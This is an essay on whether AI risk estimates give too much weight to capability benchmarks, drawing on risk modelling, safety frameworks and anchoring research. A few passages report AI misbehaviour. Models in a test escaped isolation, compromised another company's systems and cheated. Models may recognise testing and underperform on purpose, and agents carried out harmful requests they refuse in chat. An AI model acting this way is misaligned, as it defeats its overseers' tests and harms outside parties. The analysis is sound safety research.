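# Do AI Risk Estimates Overweight What Benchmarks Can Measure?

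## What goes into an estimate of AI risk, and which parts can be measured

A risk estimate describes how likely a harm is in a given period and how large it would be. AI developers, government bodies and independent researchers now make such estimates for advanced AI systems. Many of the estimates concern cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Companies use these estimates when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

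Cyberattacks and weapons fall under misuse: a person does the harm and the AI system helps. The size of the risk therefore depends on people as well as on software. Somebody has to be able to carry out the attack, has to decide to try, and has to get past whatever the target has put in the way. For one type of attack, a single multiplication puts these together:

expected harm per year = number of capable actors × attempt rate × chance of getting past defences × harm per success

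The attempt rate is the share of capable people who try in a given year. It is the measurable counterpart of intent to cause the harm. A share doesn't capture repeated attacks by the same gang, so in those cases analysts count attempts per actor instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this count in nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines actors and attempts into one number, attacks per year.

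Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people could carry out a certain attack, one in 1,000 of them tries each year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million. Multiplying these figures gives ten attempts, an average of half a success, and $10 million of expected harm a year. If an AI system doubles both the number of capable people and the success rate, expected harm rises to $40 million a year. The extra $30 million is the system's uplift, the increase in harm that comes from using it. If the true attempt rate is one in 100,000, the same system's uplift is $300,000 a year.

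The system's capability affects risk by changing the four factors, and is not itself one of them. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks. The invented example also assumes that the 10,000 newcomers try as often as the people who already had the skill. The newcomers might be more or less motivated, and no test of the model measures that.

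An attack usually takes several steps, so analysts estimate its chance of success by multiplying the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. An intrusion with five steps at 80% each succeeds about a third of the time. If one step drops to 10%, the chance of success falls to about 4%. An AI system that made the four easy steps certain would raise that only to 10%, while one that brought the hard step back up to 80% would restore the original third. If an attacker has two alternative ways in, such as a phishing email and a software flaw, with chances p and q of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), assuming the two are independent. Defender response affects the chance of success because each step's odds depend on what the target has done and how quickly it adapts. It also affects harm per success, because a company with good backups loses less.

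### What the tests observe

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known scoring, used to compare AI systems. Murray and colleagues rely on two, Cybench and BountyBench, which consist of cybersecurity tasks. The score is the share of tasks a model completes, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the benchmark.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. It may use a benchmark, but it should tie the result to a particular route to harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno advises evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the obstacle that the model removes. One public test of this kind puts an AI agent on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32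 steps. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best public proxy for the multi-step hacking that developers worry about, but not a direct estimate of success in real crime.

Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than a comparison group does with ordinary tools. CSIS reports two such studies in biology, with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the model group did.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. Writing a protocol and carrying it out are separate steps in the chain, and the first study measured only the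 writing.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring the product above because they observe people as well as software. They still don't measure the attempt rate, which is fixed at 100% because the researchers ask every participant to try.

### Records and judgement

Repeatable tests therefore provide evidence about how many people could carry out an attack and about some of the steps to success. For the other factors, analysts rely on records, which are patchy even for ordinary cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues put the world's annual cyber damage without AI at about $500 billion, based on an estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, roughly a thirtieth of the $500 billion figure. They describe aggregate harm as the best-sourced quantity in their model, but a few very costly attacks or many small ones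 could produce the same total, so analysts can infer little from it about how many attacks are attempted or how often they succeed.

Records of AI's part in attacks are even sparser. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities seldom record whether AI played a role, and that incident reports often lack detail about the tools involved. Uplift is also measured against a world without AI assistance, which becomes harder to observe as attackers use AI routinely. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues applied the same method as for cyberattacks and concluded that there was already too little evidence to support a numerical estimate.

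The remaining parts have to be estimated by judgement, preferably through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates on one attack scenario, with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities (the number of actors, attempts per actor, damage) than for probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count of attackers can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even so, the experts disagreed most about factors that no benchmark measures directly.

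Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on judgement, and they describe all of its parameter values as priors they chose for illustration. They say the evidence is weakest for release conditions, meaning how much harm changes when a developer keeps an AI model behind a controlled service instead of letting anyone download it.

### Why capability gets the most testing

The simplest reason is that a developer has access to its model and can test it before release, then again after changing a safeguard. The developer has no comparable access to a criminal group's plans, and it cannot repeat the past year with different attackers to see how the results would change.

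The other reason is institutional. Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle severe risks. A key part of these is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a company applies stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of capability. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve safety frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine. A company that has promised to act at a threshold needs a test that shows when a model has reached it.

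OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for example, depends on what a model can do. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The definition doesn't mention attackers, attempts or losses. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

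Not every threshold has this form. Google DeepMind's refers to an outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could meet OpenAI's lower "High" threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Amazon's threshold, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces, at least specifies a moderately skilled actor with undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, but not how many such people there are or how many would attack anyone.

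Developers also don't treat a test score as the whole of an assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses evaluations as proxies, with performance levels fixed in advance, and the company also weighs expert testing and other evidence before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to Risk Reports that cover threat models, protections and the overall level of risk as well as capabilities. However, the policy's central table starts with a column of capability or usage thresholds, followed by protections.

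Legal rules on AI risk refer to both harm and model capabilities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by its outcome: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to comply with the AI Act. The Code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to model each risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. It doesn't specify a method, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". The chapter is stricter about how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It normally requires measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", to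 which they may add risk estimates.

### How good the capability measurements are

Even the part of a risk estimate that comes from repeatable tests is less solid than a percentage suggests. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review focused on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers benchmarks of every sort and papers only up to 2024, so its findings may not apply to today's best dangerous capability evaluations.

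The more recent *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this problem persists. It compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. A high score on a benchmark labeled as testing a specific skill may therefore reflect general ability more than that skill, which makes it harder to use the score to estimate how well a model could perform one particular step of an attack.

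Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws known as buffer overflows. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A test result therefore proves only a minimum level of ability, since a model may fail because nobody has yet found the right way to use it.

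### When the AI system is the actor

Some estimates concern harm with no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The product needs different terms for cases like this. The number of actors becomes something like the number of running copies with enough access, and the system's propensities (its tendencies to act in certain ways when it has the chance) replace human intent.

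An AI system's propensities are easier to study than a terrorist's motives in one respect, because the developer has the system and can stage situations in which it could misbehave, apparently unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is enough. Such tests can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out, since a capable system may recognise that it is being tested. It might also underperform on purpose, which would make its capability score too low.

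Developers' written criteria for this kind of harm still give more weight to ability than to propensity. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, most of which the company calls exploratory, describe how autonomous a model is and how well it can deceive or evade monitoring. Anthropic's criteria do include evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage, though the company expects that an early case for safety may depend heavily on what the models cannot do.

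Testing one factor more than the others is not in itself an error. A careful analyst could run a hundred capability tests and remain just as uncertain about the attempt rate. It is an open question whether analysts manage this or give capability scores too much weight. They might overweight the scores because they look where evidence is easy to get (the streetlight effect) or because their later estimates shift towards a number they have already seen (anchoring).

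## The streetlight effect and anchoring defined and told apart

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke. In *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2013) traces it as far back as the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, hunting for a $2 bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. The man explains that "the light's better up here". Neither this version nor one from 1932, in the Boy Scout magazine *Boys' Life*, involves a drunk. O'Toole suspects that later tellers added the drink to explain the searcher's casual attitude to the facts. In an undated Persian version, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

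The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story in a 1964 book on the behavioural sciences. In his version, a drunkard looks for his house key under a lamp, some distance from where he dropped it. Kaplan called this habit "the principle of the drunkard's search". He was criticising philosophers who perfected formal accounts of scientific reasoning without asking whether these helped anyone understand how scientists actually reason, but he thought the same habit spoiled much of behavioural science too. Kaplan also described a different mistake, using one tool on every problem, in his "law of the instrument", under which a small boy with a hammer finds that everything needs pounding.

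### When searching in the light is a mistake

An analyst commits the streetlight effect by choosing evidence based on how easy it is to get rather than how much it could change the answer. The evidence may still be accurate, and using easy-to-get evidence is fine if it bears on the question. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) points out that someone who knows a wallet is in the dark alley wastes time by looking under the lamp, but someone who doesn't know where it is should try the lamp first and be ready to move on.

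Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the wallet is under the lamp and an 80% chance that it is in the alley. One pass under the lamp finds the wallet 90% of the time if it is there, while one pass through the alley finds it only 10% of the time if it is there. The lamp is the better place to start, because a first pass there succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, against 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% in the alley. But after one failed pass, the chance that the wallet is under the lamp drops to about 2%. A second pass there would succeed about 2% of the time, compared with nearly 10% for a first pass through the alley, so the better light is no longer a good enough reason to keep searching under the lamp.

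Estimating risk is in one way harder than finding a lost wallet, which is in a single place that may be under the streetlight. Expected harm depends on every factor in the product, and at least one of those factors is always hard to measure.

4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019) gives another reason to work where the light is, which is that the work can produce tools for searching elsewhere. Some spaces are too vast to search at random, and researchers first need new ideas, mathematics or equipment. The post also concedes that scientists sometimes trick themselves into solving an easy problem when they need to solve a hard one. This defence applies to capability testing to the extent that the testing leads to ways of studying the other factors. Uplift studies are arguably a step in that direction, though another benchmark of the same kind probably isn't.

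Some writers on AI use "streetlight effect" for a different problem. In a talk, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, the philosopher Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticised safety tests that put questions to a bare language model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make the argument at length in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In a questionnaire, a researcher might tell a model that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent, which is a model connected by software to tools and memory, would have to work out the same situation from a clutter of emails, lunch plans and fire safety policies, and it could do anything its tools allowed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when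 running as agents. They call the evidence preliminary.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also object to convenient evidence, but their objection concerns two ways of testing an AI system's behavioural tendencies, and they explicitly set capability tests aside. The worry about misuse estimates is that analysts neglect whole factors, such as the attempt rate. A developer who replaced every questionnaire with a realistic test of agents could still know nothing about attackers.

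### Anchoring

Anchoring affects how people arrive at a number, whatever evidence they have. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate by adjusting an initial value, usually by too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. The initial value may come from the wording of a question or from an unfinished calculation. When students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, their median answer was 512. The median was 2,250 among students who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

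Anchoring is harder to identify with a benchmark score than with a random number because the score is evidence. An analyst who learns that a model completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks should probably raise the estimated chance that an attack using the model succeeds. Anchoring is the part of the shift that the evidence doesn't justify. A random number justifies no shift, so any shift it causes is a bias, but for a benchmark score someone has to work out how far the estimate should have moved before calling the rest a bias.

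Either error can occur without the other. An analyst who reads only capability results and calls a risk "high" has chosen evidence for its convenience, but has made no numerical estimate that a benchmark score could anchor. Another analyst may study police records, talk to defenders and test the model, and still settle on an attempt rate too close to a figure a colleague mentioned earlier. More evidence about attackers would correct the streetlight effect but might not correct anchoring, which persisted in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments even when participants earned money for accuracy.

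The two errors can also reinforce each other. If capability scores are the only numbers an analyst has collected, they are the obvious starting point for any other estimate.

### Four similar ideas

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law's history from the economist Charles Goodhart through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern. When a developer trains a model to do well on a benchmark, the score becomes weaker evidence, but an analyst can also rely too heavily on a score that nobody has tried to game.

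The McNamara fallacy is named after the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, an article on mine clearance, links it to military metrics such as body counts. A decision-maker who commits the fallacy concludes that whatever is hard to measure doesn't matter. This goes beyond neglect, since an analyst can accept that attempt rates matter and still never look into them.

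*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) gave the name "surrogation" to managers' habit of acting as though a performance measure were the goal it stands for. In the paper's experiments, surrogation was more common when pay depended on one measure than when it depended on several. An analyst who treats a cybersecurity score as if it were hacking ability itself makes this mistake, even if the score was hard to obtain.

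The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman also describe, is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a widely reported AI-assisted attack, it would tend to make an analyst overestimate the attempt rate rather than ignore it.

### Does precise evidence deserve more weight?

The best defence of leaning on capability scores is that precise evidence should count for more than vague evidence. This is correct when the evidence consists of several measurements of the same quantity. The standard formula weights each measurement in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its standard error, the typical size of its random error. If the measurements are independent and have no systematic error, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. Suppose one test gives a model a 60% success rate on a task, with a standard error of 2 percentage points,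 and a smaller test gives 70%, with a standard error of 10 points. The first result gets 25 times the weight of the second (1/4 against 1/100), and the combined estimate is about 60.4%.

But the attempt rate and the chance of success are different quantities, so there is nothing to average. They multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(expected harm) = log(capable actors) + log(attempt rate) + log(chance of getting past defences) + log(harm per success)

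Every term on the right has a coefficient of one, no matter how well anyone has measured it. If the attempt rate is a tenth of what the analyst thought, expected harm is also a tenth of the analyst's estimate, even if the analyst knows the chance of success to three decimal places.

Weighting the factors anyway can produce absurd results. Suppose an analyst rates capability at 90 out of 100 and attempts at 0, because nobody wants to carry out this attack. The analyst gives capability 90% of the weight because the tests for it are good. The attack then has a risk score of 81 out of 100, although it will never happen.

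The precision of the evidence about a factor should affect how far it moves the estimate of that factor. If the only news about this year's attempts is a few rumours, they should barely move the analyst's estimate from the historical average. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about predicting company profits. If the available descriptions hold no information about profit, the forecaster should predict the same value, such as the average, for every company. The average still has its full effect when the factors are multiplied together. When evidence about attempts is weak, the analyst should therefore use a base rate with a wide range around it. A wide range also suggests that better evidence on that factor could narrow the overall estimate considerably.

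Capability evidence may also seem more precise than it is. Tversky and Kahneman note that people feel more confident when their inputs agree, but inputs often agree because they are redundant. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with different labels often don't measure clearly distinct abilities. Ten high scores could therefore feel like ten separate confirmations even if the other nine add little to the first.

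### Four analysts who rely on capability

Whether concentrating on capability is a mistake depends on the analyst's reasons. In the invented example from earlier, one in 1,000 capable people tries the attack each year, and the expected harm is $10 million.

One analyst leaves out the attempt rate because there are no good figures for it, and multiplies the other three factors to get $10 billion a year. Leaving out a factor is the same as setting it to one, so the analyst has assumed that all 10,000 capable people attack. This is a clear case of the streetlight effect. It is harder to spot in practice, because the analyst is more likely to write "severe risk" than "$10 billion". The calculation would be fine as an estimate of the harm if everyone capable tried.

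An experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe suggests that people can ignore a base rate when given irrelevant details. Participants estimated the probability that a man was an engineer, knowing that engineers made up either 70% or 30% of the group he came from. With no other information, they answered 70% or 30%. After reading a short description with no clue to the man's job, they answered 50% in both cases. A detailed account of what a model can do might similarly lead an analyst to neglect what they know about how rarely people attack, though the experiment didn't involve risk analysts.

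A more careful analyst gathers evidence on every factor but starts from the fact that the model completes 80% of the tasks on a benchmark. Suppose the attack is again an intrusion with five steps at 80% each, so its true chance of success is about a third. The analyst lowers the 80% to allow for the difficulty of a whole attack, but stops at 50%. This is anchoring, and it makes expected harm about 50% too high even though no evidence is missing. Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally overestimate the probability of a chain of events, which they attribute to insufficient adjustment from the probability of a single event.

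Anchoring can also lead people to underestimate risk. They tend to guess too low when an event can happen in any of several ways. If 100 gangs each have an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Someone who starts from 3% will probably guess much lower.

Looking only at capability can be reasonable when the question is how much the risk has changed and everything else is stable. If an analyst has good evidence that the number of capable people, the attempt rate and the harm per success are the same as last year, these factors cancel when the analyst compares the two years. If a new model raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, expected harm doubles, whatever the attempt rate is. But the comparison can't show whether expected harm doubled from $10 million or from $100,000.

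The evidence for stability is the weak point, and it has to come from studying attackers and defenders. A model that makes success more likely may attract more attempts, and defenders may use it too. If the attempt rate triples while the chance of success doubles, expected harm rises sixfold. An analyst who assumes attempts are stable only because nobody has counted them is still showing the streetlight effect.

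Finally, a company may decide to apply strong protections to any model that passes a certain test, acting as if somebody capable will try to misuse it. This worst-case rule doesn't involve an estimate of how likely misuse is, so neither bias applies. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity can work this way. Critics can still argue that such a rule costs too much or that the company has put the threshold in the wrong place. Anyone who later cites the crossing of the threshold as proof that attacks are likely is mistakenly treating the rule as a forecast.

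### A check for each error

These analysts may write very similar assessments, with pages on capability and a paragraph on everything else. One way to tell their reasons apart is to imagine that police could count every attempted attack but nobody could test a model's capability. If an analyst would then write pages on attempts and a paragraph on capability, they had emphasized capability because it was easier to measure.

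The analyst who left out the attempt rate fails this check, because in the reversed world they would presumably leave out capability instead. The analyst with good evidence of stability passes, because capability would still be the factor that had changed, and they would have to estimate it by judgement, however roughly. The check wrongly fails worst-case rules. A company needs a trigger it can observe, so in the reversed world it would have to pick a different one, and this wouldn't show that it had misjudged anything.

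The reversal also detects anchoring poorly, because an analyst can give every factor its proper role and still start from the wrong number. Varying the order in which the numbers appear works better. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on buffer overflows, then 71% with better supporting software. An analyst who knows both results should reach the same risk estimate whichever they saw first. If the order changes the estimate, the analyst is anchoring on the first score.

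Analysts may find it hard to apply these checks to their own work. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people don't usually notice the biases in their own probability judgements. They give the example of psychologists who conducted selection interviews and often felt considerable confidence in their predictions, even when they knew of the extensive research showing that such interviews are highly fallible.

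## Experiments on how numbers pull judgement

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so the two groups should have given about the same answer.

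Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a way to express the size of such effects:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from students who had seen no anchor, so the anchors were extreme but not absurd. Across 15 questions, the average index was about 0.49.

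### How well anchoring replicates

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of these questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found even larger effects than the original study. However, their anchors were true statements. Some participants read that the distance from San Francisco to New York is longer than 1,500 miles, and others that it is shorter than 6,000 miles. Someone who doesn't know the distance can learn something from either statement, so part of the shift in estimates may have been reasonable.

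The broadest evidence comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations and remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results). If two groups' estimates are normally distributed with means that far apart, a random member of the higher group gives a larger estimate than a random member of the lower group about 72% of the time.

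The effects varied a lot around that average. The meta-analysis found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the quantity people were estimating, and when people saw it without comparing it with anything. Paying people for accuracy also seemed to weaken anchoring, although it hadn't done so in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

These exceptions mean that the criticism of risk analysts applies to fewer of their estimates. A benchmark score is a share of tasks and an attempt rate is a share of capable people, so a model's score of 80% may have little direct effect on an analyst's estimate that one person in 1,000 attacks each year. The score is more likely to bias an estimate of the chance of getting past defences, because an analyst might well start from the score and adjust it.

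Some of the more surprising claims about anchoring have failed to replicate. *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, 2021) reports two large, preregistered tests of whether numbers can anchor people who don't consciously see them. Neither found an effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) notes that in studies of how much money people would pay or accept for something, early results were strong but later ones were weaker and less consistent.

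Psychologists also disagree about why anchoring happens. One theory is that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, but Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate one of its key results. Another is that the anchor changes how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs. An analyst anchored in that way might understand how serious a risk is but still give the wrong probability, and the error would carry into any calculation that multiplied that probability by something else.

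### Random numbers in sentencing

Judges are a useful comparison for risk analysts because both turn complicated evidence into a number. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a number that legal professionals knew to be random would influence their sentences. In one experiment, 39 judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years of experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with the relevant law. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told it was randomly generated. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

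Participants might not have believed that the demand was random, so in another experiment 52 junior lawyers produced it themselves by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded to give three or nine months. As Englich (2006) recounts in *Blind or Biased?*, 79% of these lawyers said that the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but they still gave longer sentences when it was higher. Kahneman, in a passage reproduced by Quotewise, gives the average sentences as 8 months after a nine and 5 months after a three. These averages give an index of (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3), or 0.5. Kahneman describes the dice-throwers as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, which conflicts with Englich's own account.

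These experiments were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), reports a confidence interval for the one with 39 participants that runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The wider legal literature provides stronger evidence of anchoring. Across the 16 studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, judgements differed by an average of 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after a correction for publication bias. Anchors that the meta-analysis classed as irrelevant still had an effect of 0.72 standard deviations before correction.

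Legal training did little to reduce the effect. It was 0.84 for professionals (a group that included law students) and 0.94 for laypeople, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Englich, experienced judges in the sentencing studies were as biased as junior lawyers, and differed only in feeling much more certain of their decisions.

### Anchors that carry information

Unlike a dice throw, a real prosecutor's demand reflects a trained person's view of the case, so a judge who moves towards it may be using evidence sensibly. The correct index for a relevant number, including a benchmark score, is therefore usually above zero.

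The more accurate the number is, the higher the index should be. Suppose an analyst has an independent estimate of an attack's chance of success, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A colleague converts a benchmark score into a second estimate of the same chance, with a standard error of 20 points. Weighting each estimate by 1/σ² gives the colleague's (1/400) ÷ (1/100 + 1/400), or 20% of the weight. If the colleague reports 80% instead of 40%, the analyst's final answer should therefore be 8 points higher, for an index of 0.2. If it is 20 points higher, the index is 0.5 and the other 12 points are anchoring.

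The legal experiments rarely allow this calculation, because nobody knows how accurate a prosecutor's demand is. Researchers have instead varied how credible its source is. In an experiment that Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe in *Anchoring effect*, a computer science student with no legal expertise played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months, which is an index of about 0.36.

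A number can also look relevant while containing almost no information. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) describes a survey of 167 US federal magistrate judges that included a case about a serious injury. Half the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the grounds that the damages didn't reach $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, against $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion. The threshold gave the judges almost no information about how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

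Records of actual cases are more realistic but harder to interpret. Berthet reports a study in which judges considered relevant facts such as previous convictions when setting bail in fictitious cases, but relied almost exclusively on prosecutors' recommendations in their real decisions. This could be anchoring, but the prosecutors may have known things that the researchers couldn't see in the files. A correlation between AI risk estimates and benchmark scores would be similarly hard to interpret, because on its own it could reflect either bias or good use of evidence.

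### When only one attribute has a number

Anchoring is about how one number affects another, whereas the complaint about benchmarks is partly that analysts pay more attention to capability simply because it comes with numbers. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of effect in *Does counting change what counts?*, which reports 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 participants. They found that people tend to favour whichever option is better on the attribute shown as a number, which they call "quantification fixation".

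In the most informative experiment, 2,000 online participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay (90% against 70%). The researchers presented each likelihood either as a percentage or in words, and gave everyone a key so they knew that "almost certain" meant 95%.

| Likelihoods shown as percentages | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
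|---|---|
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so putting everything in numbers had little effect on the choice. But putting one attribute in numbers and the other in words shifted the choice in favour of the numerical attribute.

The effect persisted in another experiment where money was at stake. 1,000 participants hired a worker and earned a bonus based on how well that worker had done in a trivia game. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angles game, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. Participants chose the candidate with the better maths score 66.5% of the time when the maths score was shown as a number, but 54.5% of the time when the angles score was. Maths scores predicted trivia performance better, and participants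 who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a number.

Chang and colleagues also tested several explanations for the effect. The best supported is that numbers are easy to compare, since replacing a score like 75/100 with the equivalent 51/68 weakened the effect. Participants choosing a restaurant didn't rate cost as more important when it appeared as a number, which counts against the idea that they took the number as a hint about what mattered. Ranges such as 93–97% also produced the effect, so apparent precision wasn't the main cause.

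People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to quantification fixation, but their mathematical skill made no difference. This suggests that quantitative analysts may not be immune, although the participants were not risk analysts.

In AI, an analyst might face a similar choice when deciding which of two models needs tighter restrictions, if one has a higher hacking score and the other reportedly attracts more interest from criminals. The experiments suggest that the analyst would give the score too much weight. But the shift in the experiments was an error because Chang and colleagues designed the number and the words to convey the same amount of information. A report of criminal interest may be much less reliable than a test score, and the analyst would then be right to give it less weight.

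Engel (2022), however, in *Judicial Decision-Making*, cites research on expert testimony in which qualitative statements influenced judges more than quantitative ones. One possible reason is that a court weighs a single finding instead of comparing options. This can't be the full explanation, because Chang and colleagues also found their effect when people considered just one hotel.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

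The streetlight effect involves evidence that an analyst never collects, so the closest experiments are about omissions. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, including a final branch called "all other problems".

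Participants who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to three branches (the starting system, the ignition and vandalism) and another 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so its members should have put the sum, about 46.8%, under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. They had mostly failed to count the missing causes. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to omissions.

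Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, suggested a more charitable explanation, that people may count a missing cause under a remaining branch, for example by treating some ignition faults as battery trouble. If so, they haven't forgotten the cause, and judging by the 14% would exaggerate how much they overlooked.

The experiment most closely resembles a risk assessment that leaves out a whole route of attack. But in the experiment the car has already failed to start, so the shares must add up to 100% and the missing branch's share goes to the others. A risk estimate has no fixed total, so leaving out a route makes the estimate too low, while leaving out the attempt rate makes it too high. The fault-tree results therefore support the claim that analysts can overlook what they aren't shown, but they don't imply that the resulting estimates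 will be too high.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that participants judged a branch more important when it was split into two separate branches. An assessment with ten headings on capability and one on attackers might similarly make capability seem to matter more than it does. This is an extrapolation, since the participants were dividing up causes rather than multiplying factors.

### Specialists with more time, colleagues and feedback

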